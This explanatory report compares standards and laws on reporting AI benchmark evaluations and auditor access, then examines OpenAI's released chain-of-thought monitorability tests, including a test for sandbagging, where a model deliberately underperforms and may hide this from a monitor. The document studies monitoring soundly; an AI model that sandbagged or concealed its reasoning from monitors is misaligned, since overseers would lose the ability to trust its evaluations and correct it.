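NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31. A July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft, so NIST had probably not published a final version by then.

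Canada belongs to the same network, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* covers reporting in more detail. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, covers chemical and biological evaluations in developers' published model reports. Appendix 3 of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models should evaluate them.

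None of these documents was written for statistical certificates, so the comparison with the four parts of the assistant's release is approximate:

| Document | Sampling procedure | Calibration data | Risk code | Threshold derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Practices for choosing benchmarks | Practices for running the test | Practices for analysis and reporting | Not one of its three subjects |
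| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Justify the number of items and document the splits | Separate sets, full logs, judge checked against people | Labelled versions and a commit hash | Doesn't cover interpreting results |
| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Describe the dataset as fully as is safe | Say how far people checked automated scores | Give the equation or code, with confidence intervals | Not covered |
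| STREAM | Number and type of items, with an example | Describe the grading and how it was checked | Report statistics with their uncertainty | Say which results would rule a danger in or out |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Sample size is one possible sign of validity | Giving data to the regulator is one possible proof of reproducibility | The same applies to code | Developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk |

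The threshold column is the weakest, because a developer could follow most of this advice without explaining why it chose a 5% limit or a cut-off of 0.62. STREAM comes closest, because a developer that says in advance which result would change its mind has partly committed to a limit. But STREAM is a standard for written reports. In a comparison of documentation tools, Reuel and colleagues judge that it partly covers a reporting framework and provides no format for the records of individual runs.

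The Network's guide gives the most useful advice on records. It recommends that evaluators keep the tested model's inputs and outputs, the judge's logs, the model version, the provider, the settings and the commit hash of the code. It also recommends that they record which settings they tried and discarded, which would help an auditor who suspects that the developer tried many cut-offs and reported only one. However, the guide doesn't call for publishing these records, so an evaluator could follow it completely and still refuse to show an auditor anything.

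The guide also leaves out most of what a certified alignment claim is about. It mainly covers capability tests and excludes safeguard tests and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The assistant's failure rate is one such measure. The NIST draft, as quoted by Princeton University, also concentrates on capabilities, although NIST considers many of its practices relevant to other behaviour.

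This difference matters when a developer divides its data. The Network suggests three sets with no items in common:

- two to five items for exploring by hand;
- 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20% to 30% for the final result, which nobody looks at during tuning.

If the assistant's developer had only 1,000 labels and followed these proportions, it would have about 250 for the final test. The exact binomial test would allow at most six failures, or 2.4%, and a model that fails 3.6% of the time would pass about one time in five. For a certificate, most of the labels should go to the final test. The Network, however, calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters.

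The Canadian note is more specific about what readers should receive. It recommends providing the prompt and model version for an automated judge, and the instructions for human graders. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. The assistant's two-sided interval would be about 2.5% to 4.9%. This interval is useful to a customer, but an auditor can't use it to check the 36 labels.

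The note recommends openness by default but allows evaluators to withhold dangerous material, attack methods and test questions that could end up in training data. Like the disclosure tiers discussed earlier, it separates what the public sees from what trusted bodies see. It also suggests comparing results on the published and withheld questions. If the assistant's next version failed on 3% of the published questions and 8% of comparable withheld ones, the developer should suspect that the model had learned the published ones.

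### The EU's wording on reproducibility

Of these documents, Appendix 3.1 of the EU Code comes closest to requiring reproducibility. Companies that sign the Code promise evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines reproducibility as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" when "using the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions". The stated purpose is "allowing for other researchers and engineers to validate, reproduce, or improve" the results.

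This definition covers recomputation and reruns but not replication on new prompts. It also doesn't specify how close two results must be to count as "consistent". If a rerun of the assistant produced 45 failures, the result would be statistically consistent with the original 36, but the certificate would no longer hold.

The Code then lists ways in which a developer may show reproducibility:

- a successful peer review, or an outside group that repeats the evaluation and gets the same result;
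- secure delivery to the AI Office of "adequate amounts" of evaluation data, along with code and documentation of the methods and environment;
- the use of publicly available APIs, technical standards and tools.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The list gives examples joined by "and/or", so a developer could rely on a peer review and send the AI Office no data. "Adequate amounts" could also mean a sample, which would be too little to check a claim with a margin as small as the assistant's.

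The glossary treats internal validity the same way. Its examples include large enough samples, statistical power, separate training and test data, and either blinding human labellers or reporting how often they agree. The Code presents these as ways to demonstrate validity, not as a list of documents to publish.

The terms for outside evaluation are somewhat firmer. Under Appendix 3.5, developers will have independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. They don't have to if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already judged acceptable, or if they can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.

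Under Appendix 3.4, these evaluators are to receive information that includes test sets and past evaluation results, but only "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. A developer could argue that a summary table counts as a past evaluation result. In addition, the evaluators' main job is to run their own tests, so the Code supports them better in collecting a fresh sample than in recomputing the developer's number.

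Under one provision, developers would agree not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. Without this agreement, if an auditor sent 2,000 new questions to a developer's endpoint, the developer could train on them.

Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the incentive to sign is a "presumption of conformity", where regulators assume that a company following the Code is complying with the AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The electricity supplier isn't one of them, though the company that made its language model might be.

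### What the law can compel

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Act's most relevant powers for an auditor are in Articles 91 and 92. As Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, Article 91 lets the Commission request documentation and any additional information it needs to check whether a model provider is meeting its obligations. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Article 91 looks broad enough to cover a file of responses and labels if the Commission needed it to judge whether an evaluation was sound. However,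 the file would go to the Commission, and nothing in this procedure entitles an outside auditor to a copy.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mondaq dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. One group of requests covered safety, security, monitoring and independent external evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the safety requests, so outsiders can't tell whose evaluations it is examining.

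Enforcement has continued since then. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in late November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These inquiries could lead the Commission to the evidence behind a safety claim, but they concern incidents rather than how a failure rate was calculated.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028. An audit requirement alone doesn't determine which records the auditor sees. An auditor could check that a company followed its safety plan without opening a file of labels. The access terms and scope of each audit will therefore matter more for certificates than how often audits happen. California's AB 1405 provides for a state register in which auditors would enrol. Registration could help a developer find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't give the auditor a right to data.

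The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so an auditor can't use it to force a company to release anything. The same is true of ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, which NIST and two US security agencies published on October 16. The practices concern agents that take significant actions without being instructed to. They include using independent external auditors as part of preparing for such incidents, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

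NIST is also testing models on sequestered data, which developers can't see, in a testbed launched in July 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). This is the custodian arrangement described earlier, with a public body holding the test set.

A contract is therefore an auditor's most reliable source of access. The assistant's developer could promise in its published claim to give the 1,000 records, the individual votes and the code to any auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. A large customer could make this promise a condition of buying the system.

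### What developers publish

Public reporting falls well short of these standards. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in a database of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked a basic setting. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of all results, and the maximum response length from 95.6%. Every test of an AI agent lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

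Even these figures make current practice look better than it is. The check didn't require a random seed, hardware details, or individual labels, so a result could pass it and still be impossible to recompute.

For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and a third party, third parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and developers filled in 0.0%. Some of this gap may come from how the database collects its entries, since its software could miss a setting, such as the temperature, that appears in a PDF. But a reader would still have to search a long PDF to find it.

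The benchmarks were also sparsely documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in a 28-field form, equivalent to about three complete fields. No entry linked to a preregistration.

Independent confirmation was also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these gaps could be chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error, and others reflect different settings. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume a second organisation would get the published number.

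The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do. The index covers much more than evaluations, so a high score wouldn't mean that anyone could recompute a certificate.

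In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. The total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most widespread gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, a gap that also appears in the last column of the table of standards. An auditor can't check how a company derived its risk tolerance if the company never set one.

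### OpenAI's monitorability release

OpenAI's April 2026 release is a useful case because it contains code and data, and the code changed one of OpenAI's own results. The release concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. A second model, the monitor, reads this text to detect misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour from what it reads.

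OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the full set of tests, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe what OpenAI released:

| Item | What OpenAI released | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Most datasets, except those that rely on private or restricted data | Run part of the suite on another model |
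| Metric | Code for g-mean², the monitorability score, with a new filter | Check the calculation on new or simulated data |
| Pipeline | A demonstration that uses mocked model and monitor outputs | See how the steps fit together |
| Results | Charts for GPT-5.4 thinking on the public part of the suite | Compare a rerun with the charts |

In its basic form, the g-mean² score is the share of bad behaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good behaviour it correctly passes. An outsider would need the model's actual attempts and the monitor's verdicts on them to recompute OpenAI's published scores. OpenAI describes the release as datasets and reference code, and the mocked outputs can't replace these records. A rerun would also be difficult because OpenAI usually shows outsiders a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text.

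OpenAI's system cards report results on the full suite for several models, including GPT-5 thinking and o3. Outsiders can't reproduce those totals from the public subset. Some tests are only partly public. For example, the public version of one mathematics test includes only its AIME competition problems. OpenAI handled this well by also publishing charts for the subset alone, so an outsider with the necessary access could compare results from the same tests.

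The new filter shows how much can depend on exclusion rules. In one type of test, researchers change a prompt, for example by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, and check whether the monitor can detect the effect. The model attempts each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and the effect is the difference in how often the target behaviour occurs. A problem where the change has no effect can't test the monitor, so it shouldn't count.

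OpenAI originally kept every problem with an observed effect above zero. A problem with no true effect will show a positive one by chance nearly half the time, so the rule kept many useless problems. A stricter rule would keep a problem only if its observed effect exceeded 1.96 standard errors. But applying that rule to all 60 attempts and then measuring the effect on the same attempts favours problems whose observed effects were high by chance, much as choosing a cut-off on the certification set does.

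Guan and colleagues' solution is to split the attempts at random, using 60% to decide whether to keep a problem and the other 40% to compute its score. With 30 attempts in each group, 18 are used for the decision and 12 for the score. Suppose the target behaviour appears in 3 of 18 attempts without the hint and 9 of 18 with it. The effect is 33 percentage points, above the required 29, so the problem is kept. With 8 of 18 instead of 9, the effect would be 28 points and the problem would be dropped.

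This changed the interpretation of a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. Under the old rule, monitorability appeared to fall late in a training run, which could have suggested that the model was learning to hide its sandbagging. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, and OpenAI doesn't report a score below that level, so the test no longer provided evidence that monitorability had fallen or that monitoring still worked.

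The correction seems sound, with one small reservation. The code still drops a problem if its effect in the second part of the data is zero or negative. A problem with no real effect that passes the first part therefore stays only if chance also gives it a positive effect in the second. Some upward bias should remain, although only about 2.5% of problems with no real effect should pass the first part, so Guan and colleagues' claim that splitting removes the systematic inflation is slightly too strong.

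Outsiders can test this reservation by simulation, because the post gives the sample sizes, the split and the cut-off. They can't check the sandbagging result without the attempts from that training run. OpenAI could make that check possible without publishing private prompts. For each problem and training step, it would need to release a problem number, the outcome of each attempt, the monitor's verdict, and the seed for the random split. The same kind of file would let outsiders recompute scores for the tests whose data OpenAI had to withhold.
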